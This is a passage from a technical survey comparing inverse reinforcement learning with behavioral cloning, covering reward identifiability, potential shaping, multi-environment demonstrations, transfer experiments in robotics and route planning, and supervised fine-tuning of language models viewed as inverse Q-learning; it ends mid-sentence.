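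IRL's error is partly due to the oversimplified reward, since with a separate weight for each speed it would have chosen 100, as the clone did. But an accurate clone that samples its actions can't do worse on average than the person it copies, whereas a learner that optimizes a wrong reward can. IRL methods that only match the demonstrator are less vulnerable to this. In this example, the soft-optimal policy that matches the average speed gets about −8.5.

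## When does a learned reward carry over to a changed environment?

The usual argument for transfer is that a change in the environment can break a cloned policy but leave the reward valid. This assumes that IRL finds the true goal. Suppose a driver always turns left at a junction to reach a bakery, and the city then closes the road on the left. A learner that has inferred the goal of being at the bakery can plan a new route. But the driver's demonstrations fit equally well with a preference for turning left, and a learner that infers this preference will drive up to the barrier, as a clone would.

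Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. People adjust their decisions when policy changes, so a model fitted to their past decisions can mispredict how they will respond. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite this critique as a reason to look for the rewards people actually face, since a reward that only fits their behavior may not predict what they do in a different environment.

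### A reward that transfers no better than the clone

One reward explains any soft-optimal demonstrator perfectly and is useless for transfer. Let π be the demonstrator's policy, and let β be the weight on randomness in the learner's objective. Set the reward for taking action a in state s to β ln π(a|s). If the learner follows a policy ψ, its expected reward in state s plus its bonus for randomness is

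$$\beta\sum_a \psi(a\mid s)\,\big[\ln \pi(a\mid s)-\ln\psi(a\mid s)\big] \;=\; -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\psi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies agree in that state and positive otherwise. The learner's total objective is therefore −β times the divergence from π, summed over the states it visits. This can never exceed zero, and copying π achieves zero. The dynamics determine which states the learner visits but can't make any other policy better than π, so π is optimal in every environment.

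If the driver turns left 90% of the time and β is 1, copying these odds scores 0, always turning left scores ln 0.9 (about −0.11), and choosing by coin toss scores about −0.51. These scores stay the same when the road is closed.

Some IRL methods naturally arrive at this reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence between BC and IRL, described earlier, uses exactly this kind of reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that an adversarial method can also produce it without being designed to. The method's discriminator outputs e^f/(e^f + ψ), where f is the learned reward and ψ is the learner's probability for the action. When training succeeds, ψ equals π and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so e^f equals π and f equals ln π. Fu and colleagues call this reward "entangled" with the environment because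 its value for each action depends on what was best in the original dynamics.

### How potential shaping misleads a planner

Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that explain a given soft-optimal policy. They have the form

$$r(s,a) = \beta\ln\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and v can be any function of the state. Setting v to zero gives the reward from the previous example, and setting it to the true value function gives the true reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy determines 80 of them, since the five probabilities in each state must sum to one, and leaves 20 free, one for each state. More recordings from the same environment can't reduce this number, because the formula already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy.

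Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. For example, a robot starts at a point where pressing the left button takes it to a dock and pressing the right button takes it into a ditch. The true reward is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, and the episode ends after the dock or the ditch. With no discounting, a potential of 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere moves the reward from being at the dock to pressing the left button.

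| Reward | Pressing left | Pressing right | At the dock | In the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this environment, pressing the left button earns 1 and pressing the right button earns 0 under either reward. If an electrician swaps the wires, the right button leads to the dock and earns the higher true reward. The shaped reward is still higher for pressing left, so a robot that optimizes it perfectly ends up in the ditch.

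Milder shaping can be harmless. If the dock's potential is c, pressing left earns c and being at the dock earns 1 − c. After the rewiring, a planner compares c for the left button with 1 − c for the right, and chooses correctly if c is below one half. The original recordings contain no information about c, because going left earns a total of 1 for any c.

Shaping would be safe under any dynamics if the learner recalculated the potential difference for the state it actually reached. Pressing left would then earn nothing after the rewiring. But a reward that depends only on the state and action still reflects the old destination. Adding the next state as an input doesn't necessarily fix this, because no recording shows the left button leading to the ditch.

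### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues prevent this by letting the reward depend on the state alone. A reward for being at the dock can't turn into a reward for pressing left. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), gives the discriminator a function of the form

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The two terms in h absorb the shaping, and only g is used in the new environment. Fu and colleagues show that in deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

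If two state-only rewards explain the same behavior, they must differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is a potential function over states, whichever action the learner takes. Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected potential of the next state can't either. If the dynamics are deterministic, all states reachable in one step from the same state must therefore have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked, and require a chain of links between every pair of states. The potential is then the same everywhere, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

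In a test on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward and performed optimally after the dynamics changed, while the version that could also use actions did only slightly better than random. Fu and colleagues also report successful transfer to a maze with moved walls and to a partly disabled simulated ant.

Restricting the reward to states has a drawback, because many real goals concern actions. For example, the comfort of a car's passengers depends on how hard the driver brakes, and a state-only reward can represent this only if the state includes the car's recent acceleration. In a HalfCheetah imitation test without transfer, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward on states and actions but 892 with a state-only reward.

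The proof also fails when actions have random outcomes, because equal expected potentials then don't imply that every possible next state has the same potential. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an environment with two states, A and B, where the next state is A with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The true reward is 1 in state B and 0 in state A. The states are linked because both can follow the same state. But the actions make no difference, so a soft-optimal demonstrator acts at random, and the true reward and its negative, which both depend only on the state, explain that behavior equally well.

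Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also criticize the linking condition. They propose instead that P − I must have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states when the demonstrator chooses the actions, and I is the identity matrix. In their three-state counterexample, the agent can never leave either outer state, while the middle state leads to each of the three with probability one third. All the states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2.

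However, the new condition is still not sufficient. In the environment with states A and B, P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires, but the sign of the reward is still unknown. P averages over actions, which removes the information about whether the actions have different effects.

A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), shows that randomly drawn transition matrices almost always meet the rank condition when there are many states, and attributes AIRL's poor transfer in some studies to unstable training. The same objection applies here, because these random matrices let every state lead to almost every other, whereas a robot in a room can move only to neighboring squares. It may still help in practice to follow the paper's advice and infer the reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses only fresh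 experience, which is more stable, then train in the new environment with one that reuses old experience, which is more efficient.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Recordings from a second environment can resolve the ambiguity without restricting the reward. If the demonstrator also uses the rewired robot and presses right, a reward for pressing left can't explain that choice. Shaping can match the strength of the demonstrator's preference for the dock in both environments only if the dock and the ditch have the same potential, and then it doesn't affect the choice between the buttons.

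Cao and colleagues prove that observing soft-optimal behavior in two sufficiently different environments with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that "sufficiently different" means no shaping other than a constant fits both sets of observations. Two different discount factors in one environment can also be enough.

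Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a condition on the rank of a matrix. For each environment k, let P_k be the matrix that averages a potential over the next states, and E the matrix that repeats each state's potential for all its actions. The columns of E − γP_k then generate every possible shaping. Placing the matrices for two environments side by side gives 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. Constants appear in both halves, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1, and the condition is

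$$\mathrm{rank}\,\big[\,E-\gamma P_0,\;\; E-\gamma P_1\,\big] = 2|S|-1.$$

When this condition holds, the only reward shaping the two environments share is adding a constant, so the reward can be identified up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier proof that exact transfer, even to all small changes in the dynamics, requires this level of identification unless something else restricts the reward.

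BC could also use the extra information from the second environment. A clone trained on recordings from both versions of the robot, with the wiring diagram as an input, could learn to press whichever button leads to the dock. A reward still has an advantage because a planner can apply it to an unfamiliar layout, while the clone has to generalize from the layouts it has seen.

### How different the environments must be

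The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, and it can fail badly with real data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second environment to their example. In it, the next state is A with probability 0.25, except that one action in state A raises that probability to 0.25 + x. The rank condition holds for every positive x, however small.

Suppose x is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.9 and the weight on randomness is 1. A demonstrator who prefers B takes the special action about 49.8% of the time, and one with the opposite reward takes it 50.2% of the time, so telling them apart takes tens of thousands of recorded choices. Confusing the two rewards can still have large consequences. If each action selected the next state outright, a soft-optimal agent with the true reward would choose B about 71% of the time, and one with the reversed reward only 29%.

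Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use angles to measure how much two environments differ. The shapings that an environment permits form a subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane. With limited data, each environment confines the reward to a band around its subspace, and the true reward lies where the bands overlap. This overlap is small when the bands cross at a right angle and grows longer as they approach parallel. Both subspaces contain the constants, so the smallest angle between them is always zero, and the relevant angle is the next smallest, θ₂.

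Suppose that each of the two demonstrators falls at most ε̂ short of optimal under the learned reward. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on that reward falls short under the true reward by at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. If θ₂ drops from 60 degrees to 6, the bound becomes about 91 times larger. Getting each of K demonstrators within ε̂ takes a number of recordings per demonstrator that grows as K/ε̂², apart from logarithms.

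Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound includes the factor

$$|A|^{2+1/(1-\gamma)}\,e^{2R/(\tau(1-\gamma))},$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and τ is the weight on randomness. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and R equal to τ, it is about 8 × 10¹⁵, so the bound can't tell anyone how many demonstrations to collect. It also gets worse as the demonstrator becomes more deterministic, which fits the earlier point that a noisy demonstrator can reveal more than a perfect one.

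The general pattern held in a small experiment. Two demonstrators navigated a grid with wind from different directions, and stronger wind made their environments more different. As that difference grew, the inferred reward came closer to the true one and transferred better to a third wind direction and to a windless grid in which the controls had changed places. Each demonstrator provided between 1,000 and a million recordings, far more than most real projects could collect.

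A reward learned in a single environment can still transfer approximately to similar ones, provided the largest angle between the original and new environments is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on this angle grows with γ/(1 − γ) and with the square root of |S|/|A|. With 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if the transition matrices differ by less than about 0.005 in spectral norm.

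### The error that more demonstrations can't remove

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effects of having too few demonstrations from those of having the wrong environments. The true reward in their analysis is a weighted sum of known features, and the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known degree of randomness. With N demonstrations in total, their bound on the shortfall in a new environment P is, up to constants and logarithms,

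$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N} \;+\; g_\perp(P)\,B^2.$$

In the first term, d_U is the number of independent directions in which the training environments reveal the reward, and d⋆ is a related measure that also accounts for how noisy the demonstrations are. In the second term, B is an upper bound on the size of the reward weights, and g⊥(P) measures how strongly the best policy in the new environment depends on directions that no training environment reveals.

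Only the first term shrinks as demonstrations are added. If it contributes 1 point with 100 demonstrations and the bias contributes 2, then 1,000 demonstrations reduce the total from 3 to 2.1, and adding more can never bring it below 2. The bias depends on the new environment as well as the old ones. In the example of the two buttons, we can't tell from recordings of the original wiring how the reward is split between the button and the dock. The split doesn't matter if the new environment has the same wiring, but it determines the outcome if someone has swapped the wires.

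Because the choice of environments matters, Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to request the next demonstration. It first cycles through all the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then picks the one expected to provide the most information about the reward directions that are still uncertain. With 100 environments and five identifiable directions, their bound for this rule is 20 times smaller than the bound for continued cycling, because it depends on the number of directions instead of the number of environments. In their tests, the rule needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

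The most informative environments are sometimes ones in which the demonstrator cannot succeed. In a maze test, the learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. If such a maze has an open layout, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders through it at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another. This works for simulated demonstrators, but a person in an unsolvable maze might search systematically or give up, and the learner could mistake either for a preference. Villin and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for imperfect demonstrators, with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal they are. So far, the method covers only small environments with a finite number of states.

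### Choosing among the rewards that remain

When nobody can supply more environments or restrict the reward, the learner still has to choose how to act when several rewards fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, group existing approaches by how they make this choice. Many IRL algorithms return one of the rewards that fit, which works well only if that reward is close to the true one. Other approaches choose the policy whose worst loss over all the candidate rewards is smallest, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimize the average loss, which is equivalent to planning with the average of the candidate rewards.

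The average depends on how much weight each candidate reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli prove that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally implicitly treats some demonstrator policies as more likely than others. They instead limit the size of the value function and of each action's advantage over the state's value, which gives every policy the same weight in the original environment. For a soft-optimal demonstrator who can reach every state, the average reward is then ln π, up to rescaling, where π is the demonstrator's policy.

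This is the reward described at the start of the section, which transfers no better than the clone. Lazzati and Metelli plan without a bonus for randomness, so their policy isn't an exact copy of the demonstrator's and may, for example, seek out states where the demonstrator acted predictably. But in their simulations, the policy mostly repeated the demonstrator's actions, even though each arrow command now moved the agent in the opposite direction.

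Lazzati and Metelli's result depends on what they treat as neutral. In the button example, the recordings show that going left is worth 1 point more than going right. Each candidate reward gives c points for pressing left and 1 − c for reaching the dock. Their averaging centers the value of every state on zero, including the dock, so the average reward assigns the whole point to pressing left. Centering c on zero instead would assign the point to the dock, and the robot would find the dock after the rewiring. Both averages fit the data equally well, so the only reason to prefer the second is a belief that people care more about places than buttons.

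### Solving the old and new environments together

An analyst can also resolve the ambiguity by assumption, which leaves an estimation problem. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that demonstrations come from a source environment, while the target environment provides transitions recorded under any behavior, without rewards. The analyst fixes the average reward of some reference behavior in every state. In a medical problem, for instance, this might mean assuming that giving no treatment always has an immediate reward of zero. This selects one candidate reward, but if untreated patients are worse off in some states than in others, that reward is wrong and more data won't correct it.

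The usual procedure estimates the reward from the source data, then treats it as known when planning for the target. Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target equations together. They show that the usual procedure has three main sources of error: poorly estimated source dynamics, poorly estimated target dynamics, and how far the fitted solution is from satisfying the source equations. Solving the equations together removes the direct effect of the third source, apart from smaller, second-order terms.

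An example with a single number shows how this is possible. Suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, and an imperfect optimizer returns 9.5. Inserting 9.5 on the right gives 9.55, a mismatch of 0.05. Dividing this by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, exactly the missing amount. The joint method in effect applies this correction within the target equation. But if poor data led to an estimate of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the corrected answer would be 1/0.11, or about 9.1, and the mismatch would not reflect that error. Joint solving can therefore compensate for imperfect fitting, but not for a shortage of data about the dynamics.

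Hao and colleagues' guarantees also require the source data to cover the states and actions that matter in the target environment. With that coverage, the bound on the squared error in the estimated values falls as 1/√n for both methods, where n is the number of recorded transitions in each environment. The loss in return depends on the square root of that squared error, so halving the bound on the loss takes 16 times as much data.

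They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, its discount factor and its weight on randomness. The table shows the results with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. The value error is the mean squared error of the estimated state values, and regret is the loss compared with the best target policy.

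| Weight on randomness | Value error, separate | Value error, joint | Regret, separate | Regret, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Joint solving reduced the value error by about 90% but reduced regret by only 1% to 4%. A policy depends on how the actions in a state compare, so large errors in the values can leave the chosen treatments almost unchanged. The better estimates would still help a hospital predict how well a policy will work.

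Accurate values in the target environment don't imply an accurate reward either. Hao and colleagues also tried starting from the separate solution and learning a joint correction to it. With a weight of 0.05, this lowered the value error to 6.4 but raised the reward error from 5.6 to 18.6. Much of the increase came from errors in the estimates for giving no treatment, which the method subtracts from the estimates for every other action. A reward recovered this way could work well in the target environment it was fitted for but poorly in a third.

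## Which method transfers better in experiments?

In theory, either BC or IRL could transfer better. The experiments differ mainly in what changes between training and testing, which can be the learner's starting point or goal, the layout, the physics or the learner's body.

Most of these experiments compare the methods on unequal terms. Researchers use the inferred reward to train a new policy in the new environment, often for a million steps or more, but they run the cloned policy unchanged. Some retraining or planning is unavoidable, since a reward can't choose actions by itself. But this extra training may contribute as much to an IRL win as the reward does, and it makes an IRL loss stronger evidence against the method.

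### New goals and starting points

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. They recorded 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 20 cm wide, then drew test targets from larger cubes that included the original one. About 95% of the largest cube lies outside the original. The table shows success rates.

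| Width of test cube | BC, policy unchanged | GAIL, policy unchanged | AIRL, retrained on reward | BC-IRL, retrained on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 86% | 88% | 96% | 100% |
| 40 cm | 56% | 58% | 94% | 100% |
| 55 cm | 35% | 37% | 34% | 76% |

With the 40 cm cube, retraining on AIRL's reward worked far better than cloning, but with the 55 cm cube it worked no better, despite the extra training. BC-IRL, the new method, still reached 76%, although its results varied a lot between the three training runs.

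Szot and colleagues also tested BC-IRL's original policy without retraining, and it reached 70% of the targets in the 40 cm cube. Of BC-IRL's 44-point advantage over BC, 14 points therefore came from a better policy and 30 from retraining. BC learns no reward that could be used for retraining, so the 30 points are a real benefit of IRL, but only when the policy can be retrained in the new setting.

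A simpler task shows why AIRL's reward failed far from the demonstrations. A point had to reach the center of a flat area, and four demonstrations approached the center from different directions, forming an X. AIRL gave high rewards along these paths and low rewards everywhere else, so a learner that started between the arms got almost no guidance. After five million steps of practice, its average squared distance from the goal was 0.53, compared with 0.04 for BC-IRL. AIRL's learner reached 0.08 after 15 million steps, so AIRL's reward peaked in roughly the right place but was hard to learn from.

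BC-IRL avoids this by training the policy briefly on the current reward, measuring how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrator's, and adjusting the reward to improve the match. The learner explores during this training, so the reward also has to be useful away from the recorded paths. In the point task, the learned reward rose steadily towards the goal from every direction.

### One reward for every destination

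Route planning suits IRL because the destination changes with every trip while people's preferences about roads stay much the same. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) trains maximum entropy IRL and related methods on 110 million recorded trips over a road network with 200 million states. These methods learn a reward for each road segment, and a search algorithm then finds the best path to the user's destination.

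A reward table stores one number for each state and action. A policy table needs separate entries for each destination, which would make it 200 million times larger here. A neural network policy that takes the destination as an input would avoid such a table, but Google would have to run it at every step of every requested route. Rewards can be computed once and stored, so their practical advantage is largely computational.

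Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* compared a learned reward with a baseline of estimated travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand. The learned reward increased the share of driving routes worldwide that exactly matched the traveler's choice from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. The relative improvement was 24% for two-wheelers such as mopeds, but that figure comes from a smaller test region. The comparison did not include a cloned policy, so the results show that IRL works at this scale but not that it beats BC.

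They also suggest that the reward transfers better to new destinations than to new roads. The table shows the share of driving routes matched exactly in nine test cities.

| Reward | Routes matched |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 42.7% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% |
| Separate learned reward for each segment | 49.3% |
| Both learned parts together | 50.3% |

The network can score a road it has never seen, but by itself it achieved less than half of the total improvement. The separate rewards for individual road segments contributed more, but they are useless for a new road. In Nottingham, for example, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model corrected this with a large reward for that one segment. Google trained separate models for different regions, and each lost accuracy when tested outside its own region.

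*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews research on route and activity choice up to August 2026. It concludes that evidence for transfer across road networks is still limited, as is evidence from actual interventions such as tolls or road closures.

### New layouts and new bodies

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a set of eight tasks in which a small simulated robot moves around a flat workspace, in most cases to push blocks. It might have to arrange them in a line or group them by color. People provided all the demonstrations for a task from a single starting arrangement. The tests then varied the following aspects separately and in combination:

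- **Small shifts:** everything moves by up to 5% of the possible range.
- **Layout:** the robot, blocks and goal regions start in completely new positions.
- **Appearance:** the blocks change color or shape.
- **Number:** there are more or fewer blocks.
- **Dynamics:** friction and motor strength change slightly.

These tests show which parts of the demonstrator's intention a learner has picked up. If it has learned that the goal is to line up the blocks, for example, their colors shouldn't matter. All episodes of a task also have the same length, so early endings can't give the learner hints, as they did for GAIL in some locomotion tests.

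Toyer and colleagues found that imitation methods, including BC and GAIL, depended heavily on the original arrangement and performed poorly after large changes in position or color. Common remedies, such as training on several tasks at once and randomly shifting, rotating or recoloring the training images, sometimes helped with small changes but not with more extreme ones. The benchmark results are evidence that adversarial training alone doesn't solve the transfer problem. They are weaker evidence about retraining on an inferred reward, which GAIL isn't designed to support.

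Fu and colleagues did test retraining, in two experiments that later papers often repeated. In one, a point learned to get around a wall in a maze, and the researchers then moved the wall so the point needed a different route. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forward, and the researchers then disabled its front two legs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeated both tests, explains that the disabled ant has to change its gait because it can't move sideways.

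GAIL's policies, run unchanged, scored −29.9 in the altered maze and −58.8 with the disabled ant, where a negative score means the ant made little or no useful progress. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reliably solved the altered maze. Fu and colleagues had no BC baseline. Their comparison was also uneven, because AIRL could practice in the new environment and GAIL's policy could not. *OPIRL* (2021) made the same uneven comparison.

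Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this success. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a variant of AIRL that reuses old experience could not retrain the altered ant, and its results in the changed maze varied widely. The paper suggests that the leg sizes of Fu and colleagues' ant may have made the original test easier.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with the approach from the previous section, which uses one reinforcement learning algorithm to infer the reward and another to train the new policy. They ran five transfer tests, including a maze with several barriers and an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, this approach beat the baseline, a cloned policy, and performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward.

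These are probably the clearest wins for IRL over BC after a change in layout or body. But learning the rewards took about four million steps of practice in the maze and nine million with the ant, and training the new policy took up to another million. The clone needed none of this practice, but it could not adapt to the new wall or legs.

### Changed gravity

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, changed the physics instead. They learned rewards for four simulated robots under normal gravity, then retrained the robots under gravity that varied between episodes from about half to nearly twice its usual strength. The table shows how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether a policy update was an improvement. Random guessing would give about 50%.

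| Robot | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, states and actions | GAIL | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 57% | 53% | 26% | 91% |
| HalfCheetah | 29% | 51% | 63% | 92% |
| Hopper | 56% | 24% | 70% | 93% |
| Walker2d | 61% | 42% | 60% | 94% |

AIRL's rewards were often no better than guessing, and some were much worse. Luo and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial rewards fail. First, the reward may contain shaping that depends on the original dynamics, as the previous section described. Second, by the end of training, the discriminator compares the demonstrator only with a skilled learner, so it may no longer detect poor behavior. In a test on HalfCheetah, GAIL's final discriminators gave higher rewards to unskilled behavior than to skilled behavior, so training a new policy on those rewards would favor poor behavior even if gravity stayed the same.

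Their method, DARL, addresses both problems. It converts states and actions into a representation that contains as little information as possible about the next state, which makes it harder for the reward to encode the dynamics. It also saves a discriminator every five rounds and averages all 100, so the reward includes discriminators trained when the learner was still unskilled.

DARL's rewards trained policies about as well as the true reward did, whereas the other adversarial methods failed to train a useful policy. Luo and colleagues say DARL performed no worse than a GAIL policy that they ran unchanged under the new gravity. This is a fairly modest result for a method that could train under the new gravity, and the comparison did not include BC. DARL was also sensitive to how strongly it removed information about the dynamics. Removing too little left the reward tied to normal gravity,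 and removing too much discarded information the task required.

### BC against IRL in unfamiliar dynamics

Villin and colleagues (November 2026) provide the most direct comparison of BC and IRL after a change in dynamics. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and gave each method 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. They then tested the methods in 1,000 new environments with the same true reward. Each action had a fixed outcome in the training environments and random outcomes in the test environments.

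The table shows the largest loss in any test environment relative to the best policy for that environment, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. Lower is better. Each training set contained ten environments. In the uniformly diverse sets, the researchers tried to make every pair of environments differ by a similar amount. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, some environments were much more isolated than others.

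| Method | Environments with demonstrations | Loss, uniformly diverse set | Loss, arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | one | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, environments in turn | ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, earlier selection method | chosen from ten | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, active choice | chosen from ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |

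With demonstrations from one environment, BC did better than IRL on both kinds of set, even though IRL planned a new policy for every test environment and BC used the same policy everywhere. The gaps were many times larger than the standard errors. More demonstrations would probably not have helped much, since 100 recordings already contained 10,000 choices, or 500 per state on average. The likely cause is that demonstrations from one environment leave the reward ambiguous. The planner then optimizes the wrong parts of the inferred reward along with the right ones, which can do more harm than repeating the demonstrated actions.

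Two features of the test may have favored BC. First, the true reward assigned a separate value to each state-action pair, so part of what made an action good in training remained after the dynamics changed, whereas in the earlier two-button example, pressing the left button had no value once it stopped leading to the dock. Second, each method was scored by its worst result in 1,000 environments, which penalizes a planner that occasionally makes a large mistake. The methods might rank differently by average loss.

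GAIL's reward did much worse than either, especially on the arbitrarily diverse sets, which fits the earlier point that its discriminator may not end up as a usable reward. But when all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally well on them.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Loss fell from 15.05 with BC to 3.15 with IRL that took the environments in turn, but only part of that drop should be credited to reward inference, because BC saw only one environment. RIME is a fairer comparison because it trains a single policy to imitate demonstrators in several environments. It scored 4.91 on the uniformly diverse sets, so imitation achieved about 85% of the improvement without inferring a reward for later planning. IRL's loss was about a third lower than RIME's.

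On the arbitrarily diverse sets, RIME did worse than BC from one environment. A single policy has to compromise when the same state calls for different actions in different environments, which may explain this result. But IRL that took the environments in turn barely beat BC either, with a loss of 19.59 against 20.01. Only choosing the environments carefully made a large difference, as active choice reduced the loss to 12.63. (This version chose actively from the start. The version with the theoretical guarantee, which first cycles through all the environments, scored 13.63.)

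The choice of environments therefore mattered more here than the decision to infer a reward. Imitation could benefit from this choice too, because Villin and colleagues also tested rules that pick all the environments before seeing any demonstrations. The best of these rules scored 12.64 on the arbitrarily diverse sets, almost the same as active choice. Villin and colleagues did not try giving RIME demonstrations from the same environments. In their maze test, choosing in advance did worse than taking the mazes in turn.

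It is also hard to predict which sets of environments will produce a transferable reward. The bound in the previous section improves as the angle between two environments grows. The uniformly diverse sets had an average angle of only about 2 degrees, although the researchers had aimed for 45. The arbitrarily diverse sets averaged about 33 degrees, but their rewards transferred worse. The angle between pairs of environments seems to be a poor guide when demonstrations come from ten environments.

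Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, also found that the choice of environments matters. A teacher who knows the true reward first chooses environments that rule out different wrong rewards, then chooses demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops within them. Rewards learned this way led to much smaller losses in new environments than rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread evenly. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when there were only five pieces of feedback, and comparisons did when feedback was unlimited. The baseline also taught rewards, so these results don't show whether a clone would have benefited as much.

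RIME isn't the strongest form of cloning either, because it can't adjust its policy to the environment it is in. A clone that also takes a description of the dynamics as input, like the one with the wiring diagram in the previous section, might do better, but ten environments would probably be too few for it to learn from.

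## Does reward learning beat supervised fine-tuning in language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In imitation learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then usually train it on example answers to prompts, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT is BC because it makes the tokens in those answers as probable as possible.

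These dynamics are known and deterministic, so practice can't teach the model how its environment works, which removes one of IRL's usual advantages. Practice only requires generating answers, with no need for a robot or simulator. The model also has less to learn about recovering from mistakes, because it normally can't delete a token. It can write a correction, but the mistake stays in the text.

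Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) still make the traditional case for IRL in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, including the argument that BC's errors grow quadratically. But their tutorial also reports that SFT's guarantees don't worsen over long horizons if training minimizes the loss exactly, which agrees with Foster and colleagues' bound.

### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

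SFT already fits a reward in a formal sense, because it is a special case of inverse Q-learning, the approach behind IQ-Learn, as *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves. Given the text so far, s, a language model computes a raw score Q(s, a), called a logit, for each possible next token a. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all tokens. The log-probability of a token is then Q(s, a) − V(s). Inverse Q-learning treats Q as a value function and defines the reward for a token as its value minus the value of the state it leads to, r = Q(s, a) − V(s′). The SFT and inverse Q-learning objectives then coincide, as in the earlier comparison of maximum likelihood and IRL under deterministic dynamics. The log-probability of a recorded answer equals its total reward minus V at the prompt, which is the best achievable score for that prompt. The proof assumes no discounting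 and no penalty on the reward.

However, SFT doesn't fully determine this reward. Adding 5 to every logit in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves 5 points of reward from the previous token to the next one. This is potential shaping again, and the SFT loss doesn't prevent it.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier used the same connection to build a method between SFT and IRL. For each recorded token, they minimize

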